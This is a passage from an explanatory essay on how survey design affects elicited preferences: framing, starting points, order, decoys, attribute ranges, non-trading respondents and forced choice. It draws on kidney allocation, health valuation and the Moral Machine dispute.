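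There is some evidence that wording changes answers even when the figures are hard to misread. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, asked 404 Chinese medical students to choose between surgery and radiation. The version with death figures said that 50 of 100 surgical patients die in the operation and "10 of the 50 survivors" die within five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery). Those advising a patient averaged 3.41 with survival figures and 2.16 with death figures. Those choosing for themselves averaged 2.64 and 2.28, a gap small enough to be chance. The evidence that wording affected advisers more than choosers is borderline (p = 0.045). If it holds up, it matters for surveys about allocating kidneys, which ask people to decide for others.

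A designer also cannot correct for wording by assuming that it always pushes answers the same way. In other experiments by Tversky and Kahneman, people tended to take the safe option when the outcomes were gains, such as lives saved, and to gamble when they were losses. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four attempts to repeat findings from their 1981 paper on this, all successful. The lung-cancer problem shows the opposite pattern, because people are more likely to choose surgery, the option with the immediate risk, when they are given survival figures.

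How a problem is divided into pairs of options can also affect the answers. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to consider together. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Nearly three-quarters picked both majority options, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either outcome. When people saw the combined gambles side by side, they always chose the better one. An analyst who had only the separate answers would have fitted weights that lead to the worse combination.

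Showing people both versions of the figures may not produce a neutral result. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the students who saw only survival figures. They also cite an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues in which people who saw both survival and mortality curves were more likely to prefer preventive surgery than people who saw only mortality curves. Giving separate counts for each period is an easy improvement, because it at least rules out the arithmetic mistake. To find out whether an effect remains, a researcher has to randomly assign people to equivalent wordings and compare their answers.

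### Starting points

A time trade-off has to begin with some offer, such as two or eight years in full health, and there is no correct first offer. If people adjust too little from the first number they hear, their answers will depend on it. This dependence is called the starting-point effect.

Researchers in Norway measured the effect of starting points in a web survey that asked 1,249 people to compare two lives. Life B was always ten years in full health followed by ten years in a described state of illness. Life A was spent entirely in full health, and its starting length was set at random between 10 and 20 years. The survey then lengthened or shortened life A a year at a time, and by half-years near the end. Someone who found the two lives equally good when life A lasted 17 years valued seven extra years of full health as highly as ten years of illness, which gave that state of illness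 a value of 0.7. Each person valued eight states of health, always from the same starting point.

Each extra year in the first offer raised the final answer by an average of 0.19 years, or 0.019 on the value scale. The average value rose by 0.19 between the lowest starting point and the highest. That estimate excludes people whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task, for instance by rating the mildest state below the worst. With everyone included, the rise was 0.37. The true effect on attentive people may be somewhat above 0.19, because some people were excluded for valuing every state at or below death, and a low first offer can itself produce such answers. But the effect could be smaller in face-to-face interviews, because these respondents had nobody there to explain the task or keep them engaged.

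The order of the eight states and the relative distances between them hardly changed. The values can therefore be used safely to compare improvements in health, but not to weigh those improvements against longer life. Suppose a low starting point gives two states values of 0.5 and 0.7, and a high one gives 0.69 and 0.89. A treatment that moves a patient from the first state to the second adds 0.2 QALYs a year either way. But as with the new British value set, the higher values favour extending life over curing illness, here only because of the starting point.

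Varying the starting point at random is better than using a single one, but it doesn't recover the values people would otherwise have given. If an answer moves about a fifth of the way towards the starting point, and the starting points average 0.5, then a state worth 0.9 comes out at about 0.82 on average and a state worth 0.1 at about 0.18. The errors cancel only for states worth close to 0.5.

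#### Consistent answers at an arbitrary level

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found a similar pattern in what people would pay for ordinary goods (*Coherent Arbitrariness*, 2003). *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a later paper from the same group, describes one of the experiments. Business students said whether they would buy products such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for each. For one bottle of wine, students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth offered $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth offered $27.91.

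The digits are effectively random, so the two groups should have had the same tastes. Each student still offered more for the better products. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the first valuation is partly accidental and later ones are consistent with it. Attempts to repeat such experiments have had mixed results, and some found much weaker effects, so the threefold gap in the price of wine is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. The Norwegian health survey found a smaller shift of the same type.

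Consistency checks can miss this effect because they compare a person's answers with one another, and an arbitrary first answer affects all of them alike. A dominance test, for example, checks whether a person prefers an option that is better in some respect and worse in none. The business students could have passed it, and a test of transitivity too, while offering three times, or a third of, what they would have offered with a different number. Exposing the effect requires comparing groups of people who started from different numbers.

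Pairwise choices avoid the most direct form of the problem because nobody adjusts a number step by step. But a discrete choice experiment needs an attribute such as years of life or money to turn scores into usable values, and the particular amounts shown in the survey can also influence people's choices.

### The order of attributes, questions and options

#### Which attribute comes first

The EQ-5D always lists mobility first and anxiety or depression last. In several valuation studies, mobility has carried the most weight. This might reflect how much people care about walking, or only that they pay most attention to the first item.

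In *Is dimension order important when valuing health states using Discrete Choice Experiments*, Mulhern, Norman and colleagues (2017) randomly divided 1,073 Australians into three groups. The first group saw the health dimensions in the standard order. In the second, the order varied between people but stayed the same for each person, and in the third it changed with every question. All three groups answered questions from the same set of 120. A statistical test found no significant difference between the groups' weights, and mobility still had the largest weight in the third group, where it appeared first only about a fifth of the time.

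The lack of a significant order effect is reassuring but not conclusive. A joint test for any effect of an attribute's position gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Pain ranked third in the first group and first in the second, and the value of the worst state was −0.79 with the standard order but −0.98 when the order varied. With about 360 people in each group, the study could have missed differences large enough to matter in a funding decision.

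In other experiments, order changed the weights without a consistent pattern. Mulhern, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Valuing Health Using Time Trade-Off and Discrete Choice Experiment Methods*, interviewed people in the UK face to face and found that the weights varied with the order under both methods, but in no clear direction. Tsuchiya, Bansback and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating the five dimensions of the EuroQol instrument*, tested four rearrangements on another British sample. Several weights changed, but attributes did not consistently gain weight from coming first or last.

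Wang, Rowen and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment*, had 2,463 people in the UK and Australia compare lives described by 13 attributes, with either health or wellbeing listed first. Only four of 78 comparisons between weights differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce, even though a longer list might be expected to strengthen the effect of order because people have more to skip. The range of values did change. In the UK, the worst possible state was valued at −0.63 with health first and −0.79 with wellbeing first. In Australia, the change was smaller and in the opposite direction (−0.59 and −0.54).

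The order of attributes seems to matter little for their relative weights, and somewhat more for where the bottom of the scale lies. Giving each respondent a different but fixed order takes little effort and lets the analyst estimate any order effect separately from the weights.

#### What people have just judged

Earlier questions change answers more than the order of a list does. In *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states* (Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues, 2019), 1,197 people in Spain each valued three health states in a randomly assigned order. The table shows average values for the mildest and most severe states in one set.

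| | Valued first | Valued third |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems with usual activities only | 0.81 | 0.92 (after two worse states) |
| Some problems in all five areas | 0.59 | 0.44 (after two better states) |

Contrast is part of the explanation. A moderate illness seems worse after a mild one, just as lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water. Pinto-Prades and colleagues add a second cause, which doesn't depend on any change in how people see the illness. Suppose a person has only a rough idea of how to value two states, and could put the better one anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60 and the worse one anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. Asked about the better state first, the person says 0.52. To stay consistent, they must then put the worse state below 0.52, though they could have gone as high as 0.55 if asked about it first. Uncertainty combined with a wish to be consistent therefore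 produces a bias, even if the uncertainty is as likely to raise an answer as to lower it.

Randomising the sequence does not cancel out its effects here, although survey designers usually expect it to. In the experiment, first answers alone put the mildest and most severe states 0.22 apart. The gap was 0.38 for people who went from best to worst and 0.33 for people who went from worst to best, so mixing the two sequences equally would give a gap of about 0.35. The mildest state in a survey can only follow worse ones, so the sequence can only raise its value, and it can only lower the value of the most severe state. The benefit of a treatment that takes patients from the most severe state to the mildest would therefore appear more than 50% larger than it does on the first answers.

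Pinto-Prades and colleagues warn that their design may exaggerate the effect, because respondents had only three states to keep in mind and could compare them and be consistent unusually easily. But order also affected simple choices. When the more severe state in the table came first, 8.9% of people preferred immediate death to 20 years in it, compared with 19.0% when it came after two milder states. Neither fatigue nor the arithmetic of trading years explains this difference well, because people were choosing between two options near the start of the task.

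A researcher can check for this by estimating the weights from first answers alone and comparing them with the weights from all the answers. The drawback is that using only first answers throws away most of the data. Showing people the full set of states before they value any of them might also help, since everyone would start with the same comparisons in mind.

#### Left and right

A pair of options also has a layout. When people compare two replies from a chatbot, one appears on the left or comes up first, and a rater who is tired or undecided may favour that side. The Bradley–Terry model can accommodate such a habit with one extra term, *b*:

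$$\text{log-odds of choosing the left reply} = s(\text{left}) - s(\text{right}) + b$$

If *b* is 0.2, people choose the left one of two equally good replies 55% of the time. This does little harm if a computer assigns the sides at random, because the habit then helps each reply about as often as it hurts it. The harm comes when position is correlated with some other difference between the replies. If a developer always put the new model's replies on the left, an AI no better than its predecessor would win 55% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on them would learn to prefer the new model's style. Random sides prevent this and let the developer estimate *b*. Showing some pairs to the same rater twice, with the sides swapped, would identify which raters have the habit, though people also change their minds for other reasons.

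### What else is on display

#### A third option

In the invented example earlier, kidney patient A would gain 15 life years, while patient B would gain only eight but scores higher on the other attributes. If we add a patient C who would gain 13 life years and matches A in every other respect, nobody has a reason to choose C over A. But B is not better than C in every respect, because C would gain more life years.

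Patient C is a decoy. Adding such an option can make people more likely to choose A, perhaps because A clearly beats C and B does not. The usual random utility models cannot produce that result, because when each option has a fixed score, a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. In the three-option version of Bradley–Terry, it takes them in proportion. If 45% of people chose A and 55% chose B before C was added, those who still choose A or B must split 45 to 55.

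Forced choices between two options avoid this problem because there is no third option to act as a decoy. This advantage is easy to lose. If a developer saves time by having raters rank four replies at once and then splits each ranking into pairs, the other two replies could have influenced how raters judged each pair. People may also still be thinking of an option from an earlier question, as in the Spanish survey.

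#### The range of levels

A five-year wait looks long in a survey where nobody has waited more than five years, and ordinary in one where waits run to ten. People who judge each difference against the range they have seen will give a year of waiting less weight in the second survey.

In the extreme case, the whole range of waiting times counts the same however wide it is. If the longest wait always adds 1.0 more to a patient's score than no wait, each year of waiting has a weight of 0.20 in a survey with a five-year range and 0.10 in one with a ten-year range. If a life year has a weight of 0.10 in both surveys, a year of waiting is worth two life years in the first and one in the second, though nobody's view of waiting has changed. Real respondents presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and ignoring the range altogether.

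Asking two-option questions avoids the decoy effect, which needs a third option, but it doesn't stop the range from affecting answers, because people pick up the range from the whole series of questions and from the instructions. Someone who has answered ten pairs has seen 20 patients and has a good idea of what counts as a long wait. Being influenced by the range isn't always a mistake, since a respondent who knows nothing about kidney waiting lists might reasonably take the survey's range as information about what is normal.

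Designers also have practical reasons to change the range. Tsuchiya and colleagues used lives of six, eight and ten years, where an earlier study had used one, five and ten. They reasoned that if one life were ten times as long as the other, almost everyone would choose it whatever the state of health, and the answers would contain little information about health. That makes sense, but it makes the range depend on what is convenient to estimate. Mulhern and colleagues list the range of durations among the design choices that may affect values more than the order of the attributes does. The safest range is the one that the eventual decisions will involve, and giving a second group a wider or narrower range would show how much the range affects the answers.

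#### Attributes left in or out

Adding or removing an attribute can change the weights of the others. Tsuchiya and colleagues removed one of the EQ-5D's five areas at a time and gave each version to a different group of respondents. Of the 36 statistically significant weights in the shortened versions, 33 were larger than in the full version. The weights would have stayed the same if people judged each area separately.

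In the full version, extreme problems in all five areas had a value of −0.77. In four of the five shortened versions, extreme problems in the four remaining areas had an even lower value. This makes little sense at face value, because the instructions told people to assume that they had no other health problems. Respondents apparently assumed problems in the missing area anyway. A person who cannot walk, wash or work and is in extreme pain is probably depressed as well, and it takes some effort to imagine otherwise. When the survey leaves out depression, respondents may give part of its weight to the remaining areas.

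Splitting one of the questionnaire's combined attributes also changes the results. Separating pain from discomfort raised the value of the worst state by about 0.10, and separating anxiety from depression lowered it by about 0.12. Both changes are larger than the smallest difference that matters on this scale, which earlier studies estimated at 0.04 to 0.07.

Wang and colleagues report a similar shift when attributes are added. In earlier valuations of a nine-item questionnaire, anxiety was the least important item, and having no control over one's life was among the top five. In their 13-item version, which adds vision and hearing, anxiety moved into the top five in the UK and having no control fell close to the bottom. These were separate surveys, so other differences between them may have contributed. The experiment by Tsuchiya and colleagues is better evidence because it assigned the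 versions at random.

Missing attributes are harder to correct than a badly worded question, because no list of attributes is complete and it is sensible for respondents to guess at what a thin description leaves out. A designer can ask people afterwards what they assumed, and can test whether adding the most likely assumption as an explicit attribute changes the other weights. But nobody should take a weight from one list of attributes and use it in another, because the weight given to a year of waiting, for example, depends on what else is listed.

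### A survey that measures its own effects

All these effects can be measured because the designer controls their cause. To check whether its kidney survey is sound, a hospital can randomly assign respondents to groups, called arms, that see the same pairs of patients in different forms. One arm reads each patient's chance of surviving five years and another reads the chance of dying. A third arm sees a wider range of waiting times, which requires some new pairs, though the old ones can be kept. Within every arm, a computer randomises the order of the pairs, the side on which each patient appears, and the order of the attributes for each respondent.

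The analyst then fits weights to each arm and compares them. The raw weights can be misleading, because their overall size depends on how much random error the answers contain. In this invented example, arm 1 is the standard survey.

| | Life year | Year of waiting | Dependent | Life years per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Arm 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2 |
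| Arm 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |

All the weights in arm 2 are half those in arm 1, so the exchange rates are the same. People in arm 2 have the same priorities but answer less consistently, perhaps because the wording is confusing. In arm 3 only one weight differs, so the measured priorities have changed. A simple test for equal weights would flag both arms as different from arm 1.

Mulhern and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a pooled model in which all three arms had the same weights, apart from one scaling factor for each arm. They compared it with separate models that let every weight differ. A much better fit from the separate models would have meant that priorities differed between the arms. The separate models improved the fit by no more than chance would produce, and the scaling factors were also close to one another (1, 0.94 and 1.00).

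Such a test needs far more people than surveys often have. If each person answers once, it needs about 390 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two arms in the share who choose one patient. For a five-point difference, it needs nearly 1,600 in each arm. Repeated answers from the same person help, but less than the same number of answers from new people. A small survey may find no significant difference even when one exists, so the hospital should decide beforehand how large a change in an exchange rate it could tolerate, then check whether the data rule out a larger one.

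If the arms disagree, averaging them gives an answer that depends on which versions the designer happened to include. Running the allocation separately with each arm's weights is more useful. The hospital can then offer kidneys with some confidence to patients who rank near the top under every set of weights. Where the ranking changes with the wording, the survey has not settled who should come first, and the hospital needs some other reason for its decision.

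## Respondents who do not trade off or cannot decide

A hospital can compare exchange rates between the arms of its survey only if its respondents have them, and some may not. A person might always give the kidney to the patient with more dependents, and consider life years or waiting time only when the patients have equally many. This is called lexicographic responding, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Other people cannot decide between the patients in some pairs, but a forced choice makes them pick one anyway. In both cases, the survey produces a complete set of answers, and the software will estimate weights from them.

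### When no amount is enough

For a lexicographic respondent, no number of extra life years would make up for one fewer dependent, so the weight on a dependent would have to be infinitely larger than on a life year.

The problem appears when an analyst fits a model to one such person's answers. Suppose she sees 20 pairs in which one patient has one more dependent than the other, and she picks that patient every time. Leaving the other attributes aside, a weight of 3 for a dependent gives each of her choices a probability of 95%, and all 20 together 38%. A weight of 5 raises that 38% to 87%, and a weight of 10 raises it to 99.9%. Raising the weight always raises the likelihood, so there is no maximum-likelihood estimate. The software either reports an error or returns a large weight that depends on its settings.

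People who trade off can give the same answers as people who don't. If someone thinks a dependent is worth 25 life years, and the patients in the survey never differ by more than 20, she will always choose the patient with the extra dependent. Her answers show only that she values a dependent at more than 20 life years.

Most surveys pool many people's answers, which hides the problem. Suppose 100 people compare patient A, who has a dependent, with patient B, who would gain more life years. Seventy of them trade off, and each has a 30% chance of choosing A. The other thirty always choose the patient with the dependent. On average, A gets 21 votes from the seventy and 30 from the thirty, or 51 in all. An analyst who fits a single Bradley–Terry model will put A's score 0.04 points above B's and conclude that people are almost indifferent, when in fact the seventy favour B by 0.85 points and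 the thirty would choose A whatever B stood to gain.

The pooled exchange rate is wrong too. Suppose that a life year has a weight of 0.10 for the seventy people who trade off, and that B now gains ten more years. Their chance of choosing A falls from 30% to about 14%. The other thirty still choose A, so A's total share falls from 51% to about 40%. A pooled model fitted to that drop gives a weight of about 0.05 per life year, which is half the right figure for the seventy and meaningless for the thirty. The error grows as B pulls further ahead, because the model predicts that A's share will approach zero, but it can't fall below 30%.

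A model that gives each of several groups of respondents its own weights can sometimes recover the split between them, but the analyst has to suspect a split first.

### A priority, a shortcut or a narrow range

Respondents may choose by one attribute for different reasons. One may believe that a parent's claim always comes first, in which case there is no exchange rate to find and the analyst should record the rule itself. If she is tired or confused and uses dependents as a shortcut, her answers reveal little about her values. If the survey varies life years too little to change her choice, a wider range would produce an ordinary weight.

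Listening to people as they choose helps to tell these apart. Yiu, Al-Janabi and colleagues (2022), in *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, asked 14 people in the UK to think aloud while comparing states of mental well-being, each described by seven items. Six chose by only the one or few items that mattered most to them. One man said he went "instinctively" for the option in which you are relaxed and have people close to you. Four people counted how often each level appeared, and nine preferred states without extreme levels. Seven items are a lot to weigh at once, so much of this looks like people simplifying the task rather than acting on principle. With so small a sample, the true share who don't trade off could be anywhere from under a fifth to about 70%.

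A larger study looked for such rules in the answers themselves. Lipman and Reckers-Droog (2024), in *Comparing heuristic valuation processes between health state valuation from child and adult perspectives*, reanalysed the choices of 805 people in four European countries. Each person compared nine pairs of health states, described using a version of the EQ-5D with five areas of health and three levels per area. The original study had randomly assigned people to consider either an adult's health or a ten-year-old's. The table shows how many people gave answers that all fitted a given rule.

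| Rule | Adult's health (399 people) | Child's health (406 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility alone | 33 | 31 |
| Self-care alone | 0 | 0 |
| Usual activities alone | 2 | 0 |
| Pain or discomfort alone | 15 | 43 |
| Anxiety or depression alone | 53 | 29 |
| All five areas, in the person's own order of importance | 0 | 0 |

In both groups, 103 people, or about a quarter, fitted a rule based on a single area. Nobody fitted the full lexicographic rule, in which people go through the areas in the order of importance they had given in an earlier task.

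Probably fewer than a quarter of people really ignored everything else, because nine pairs can't always distinguish someone who looks at only one area from someone who gives it more weight. In every pair where mobility differs, someone who weights all areas almost equally but mobility slightly more would make the same choice as someone who looks only at mobility. The pain rule is much harder to match by accident, because someone who weighted the other four areas equally would have to give each level of pain more than five times the weight of a level of anything else. The 15 and 43 people who fitted the pain rule are therefore better evidence of a real refusal to trade off than the 33 and 31 who fitted the mobility rule.

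The rise from 15 to 43 could reflect a real priority, since adults in earlier interviews were determined to spare a child suffering. But people thinking about a child also made slightly more of their choices in under four seconds (9.4% compared with 8.2%), which suggests they used shortcuts somewhat more. Lipman and Reckers-Droog call their evidence indirect, and it can't show how much each explanation contributes.

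Predictive accuracy can't settle whether respondents trade attributes off at constant rates. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 55 people's choices between kidney patients. Their model first transforms each attribute, for instance by treating any number of dependents above zero as the same, and then combines the results into a choice. In the two studies that supplied the data, it correctly predicted an average of 90% of held-out choices. Ordinary logistic models, which assume constant exchange rates, correctly predicted 90% and 89%.

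Models with similar average accuracy can still differ on what a particular participant values. According to the two-stage model, one participant cared a lot about whether a patient had any dependents, but much less about whether there were one or two. Extra life years counted in that model only for patients with no dependents. The logistic model predicted this person's choices almost as well (76% correct against 78%) but missed the interaction between dependents and life years. A hospital that used it would favor patients with dependents for extra life years that this person disregards. Accuracy was similar because the two models agree on most pairs, so it matters a great deal whether the hospital's real cases resemble those pairs.

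A more direct test is to offer extreme compensation. A designer could ask whether the kidney should go to a parent who would gain one more year of life or to a childless patient who would gain thirty. Someone who switches to the childless patient was already trading off. The designer can ask those who don't switch why, although asking may change their answer. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, two participants changed their minds about whether dependents mattered at all when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

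### Deleting the people who don't fit

Some analysts delete lexicographic respondents before they fit the model. They have a reasonable case. The standard model assumes that people trade off, and a minority who don't can badly distort the pooled weights, as in the example of the 100 voters. Some of those people may also not have been paying attention.

Emily Lancsar and Jordan Louviere, two specialists in choice experiments, argued against such deletion in 2006, and I think their argument is stronger.

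In the example, deleting the thirty respondents would cut A's share of the vote from 51% to 30% and reverse the majority. They may hold the firmest views in the survey. The model would fit better, but only because the analyst had removed the people whose choices it couldn't describe.

Answers that look irrational can also have reasons behind them. A 67-year-old woman who thought aloud for Yiu and colleagues rejected the state with the best possible level on every item. She found it "too perfect" and said that ups and downs were normal and healthy. Software that screens for careless answers would flag her for preferring an option that was no better on any item. But she had understood the question and disagreed with the assumption that more is always better.

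Analysts can avoid most of these losses by keeping everyone in the data, fitting separate groups and reporting how much the results change without the suspected rule-followers. Deleting respondents is easier to defend when the reason is unrelated to their values, such as a failed attention check, and when the analyst chose the criterion before seeing the answers.

### Indifferent or torn

People who do trade off may still be unable to choose, either from indifference or from conflict, which Flanigan and Si distinguish. Someone asked whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent because they have little reason to choose either. Someone who must choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers is in conflict because they have strong reasons for each choice.

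Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate. Let *s*⁺ be the total weight of the considerations that favour A, and *s*⁻ the total weight of those that favour B. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, then define the two states:

$$\text{Indifference: } s^+ + s^- < \tau_1$$

$$\text{Conflict: } s^+ + s^- \geq \tau_1 \ \text{ and } \ |s^+ - s^-| < \tau_2\,(s^+ + s^-)$$

Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. If *s*⁺ is 0.05 and *s*⁻ is 0.04, the total is 0.09 and the person is indifferent. If *s*⁺ is 0.45 and *s*⁻ is 0.44, the total is 0.89 and the person is in conflict. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, which is 0.01 in both cases, so it predicts the same near-even split. Yet an indifferent person would accept either rule, while a person in conflict might find both hard to accept.

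Some respondents to kidney surveys seem conflicted. One interviewee had to choose between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years, and one who had no dependents and would live twenty. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the interviewee said. Flanigan and Si searched 20 such interviews for signs of indecision, and 18 of the interviews contained at least one. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so this doesn't mean that 18 people were unable to decide.

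#### What forcing an answer might cost

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate the resulting losses. They created 40 artificial people, each with known weights on five attributes, and had a program learn the weights from forced choices. The program assumed that everyone followed Bradley–Terry, but when the artificial people were undecided, they followed one of the habits in the table instead. Each loss is a share of the gap in value between the best and worst available decisions.

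| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important attribute that separates the options | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the patient most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average decision was hardly worse, but the error in the weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. It was negligible when undecided people answered as Bradley–Terry assumes. The larger error would be acceptable for a hospital that wants only a ranking of typical patients, but not for one that wants to publish an exchange rate between waiting time and life years.

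The second habit is another possible explanation for lexicographic answers. A person may trade off attributes whenever the choice is clear and use only the most important one when they cannot decide. In the simulations, this habit exaggerated that attribute's weight in 38 of 40 cases.

#### What "I cannot decide" might add

Saying "I cannot decide" can be more informative than making a choice. In the heart-transplant example with two outcomes, the first choice showed only whether the weight on survival was above or below 0.5. Indecision would have suggested that the weight was close to 0.5.

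In a second set of simulations, Flanigan and Si let the artificial people report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale with a maximum of 2. With forced choices it was 0.16, even though undecided people now resolved their indecision exactly as the program assumed. When the program discarded the undecided answers, the error was 0.34. Allowing indecision brought the error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is a realistic number to ask a real person. Separate buttons for indifference and conflict barely sped up learning any further.

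These results depend on simulated people who report their indecision honestly, and on a program that picks each question to be as informative as possible. Forced choices did better when the thresholds for deciding were so high that the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. Real respondents might say they are undecided to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge.

### What people do when they can toss a coin

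In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed two groups of people 15 pairs of kidney patients. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose one patient from each pair. The second, of 62, could also choose to "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

An analyst could treat those 275 answers as missing or count each one as half a vote for each patient. The table compares both methods with the forced answers.

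| | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced choices | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers left out | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin answers split evenly | 77% |

Neither method reproduces the forced result, and both differences are larger than chance would explain. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin tosses went to the more popular patient when people had to choose. The undecided respondents apparently leaned toward that patient too, but less strongly than everyone else did.

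Forcing respondents to choose can make a trivial difference look decisive. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who were forced to choose overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but most people tossed a coin when they had that option. Suppose 90% choose the lighter drinker. A Bradley–Terry model would then give one weekly drink a weight of 2.2, and a survey made up of such pairs would imply that a difference of ten drinks outweighs almost anything else. The respondents may only have been using the drink to break a tie. Pairs in which drinking competes with other attributes would give it a much smaller weight.

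In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues studied why people choose the coin. They showed 40 pairs of patients each to 132 people who could toss a coin and 132 who couldn't. Of the people who could, 26 never did. The researchers fitted several models to the answers of the other 106. A model in which people toss a coin when the patients are nearly equal in value fitted best for 29 of them. For another 22, the best model was one in which people toss a coin when both patients have strong claims, which is closer to conflict than to indifference. A neural network that offers no explanation fitted best for 30, and various other models fitted best for the rest.

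Some of these classifications are surely wrong, because there were only 20 answers per person to fit each model. But they are enough to cast doubt on the usual assumption that an undecided person sees no difference between the options.

### The Moral Machine dispute

The best-known argument about forced choices concerns self-driving cars. The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed visitors an accident in which a car must kill one of two groups, and asked them to choose which. In 2018, Edmond Awad and his colleagues published estimates of how nine attributes affected about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people. People strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to save women over men, fit people over unfit people, and people of high social status over people of low status.

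Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the website gave people no way to say that such characteristics shouldn't count. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and UK to answer with or without an option to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. People preferred equal treatment on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

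The third option didn't mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. In a second study, of 843 people, Bigman and Gray reworded it so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), though 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal characteristics. This last result is weaker than it looks because the second car used age, gender and status together, so anyone who wanted age to count but not gender had to accept both or reject both.

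#### The reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, answered in the same issue of *Nature*. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they accepted that their website gave people no explicit way to ask for equality. But they argued that every accident involved at least two attributes, so someone who thought age irrelevant could ignore it and decide by the others. If millions had done so, age would have shown no effect. This is true of the average, but an average effect of zero could mean either that everyone ignored age or that half the visitors favoured the young and half the old.

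Awad and colleagues' second argument was that wording affects people's answers. "Treat equally" sounds pleasant, while "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" describes the same policy and sounds dreadful. Even the more neutral wording in Bigman and Gray's second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues also defended forced choices as a way to measure priorities against each other, since people asked about one attribute at a time never have to give anything up.

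Awad and colleagues then presented unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after 13 decisions. It had a slider for each attribute, which they could put in the middle to express equality. Among the 585,531 people who opened it and moved at least one slider, the strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common position was equality, but people's choices had shown only weak preferences there. The sliders and choices clearly disagreed only on social status, where the choices had favoured high-status people and the sliders favoured equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed a bias that people wouldn't want a car to act on.

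The slider answers are less independent of the choices than they seem, because each slider began at a position estimated from that person's own choices. The starting-point effect could make the answers match the choices even when the person's views don't. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they used only sliders that people had moved, but someone can move a slider and still not move it far enough to reflect their view.

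#### Age and gender come out differently

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that treating people equally by ignoring their personal characteristics leaves open what a car should do. They gave 102 people a third option that specified a rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. As the table shows, the third option was chosen more often when the rule was to stay on course (76%) than when it was to choose at random (67%) or alternate (61%).

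| Third option | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 98% | 77% |
| Decide without considering the characteristic | 93% | 61% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 90% | 41% |

The samples differ, so the comparison between rows is rough, but the answer for gender barely depends on the wording. Both sides of the dispute agree that most people want a car to ignore gender. A programmer who took the 87.7% from the forced version as a reason to make cars favor women would badly misread what most people want. For age, the majority view changes with how the alternative is described. Bigman and Gray were right that forced choices can hide a wish for equality, but their figure for age overstates how firmly people hold that wish.

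### Reasons to insist on an answer

Letting people opt out also loses information. If they opt out of 30% of the choices, as they did in the kidney experiment, the survey will probably miss many of the close ones, which are the most informative about exchange rates. It will also miss the leanings that undecided people reveal when forced to choose. Analysts can make up for these losses only if they have a sound way to interpret the undecided answers.

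People may also opt out to avoid an unpleasant question. McElfresh and colleagues cite psychological research in which people facing moral decisions didn't want to "play god" and preferred to leave the decision to someone or something else. That is understandable, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients still has to choose, since withholding the kidney would help neither patient. If many respondents decline to weigh life years against waiting time, someone on the hospital's staff will do it instead, with less public scrutiny.

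But some people who choose the coin mean it literally. They may think a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney between two patients with strong claims. An analyst who forces them to pick a patient excludes a policy the hospital could adopt.

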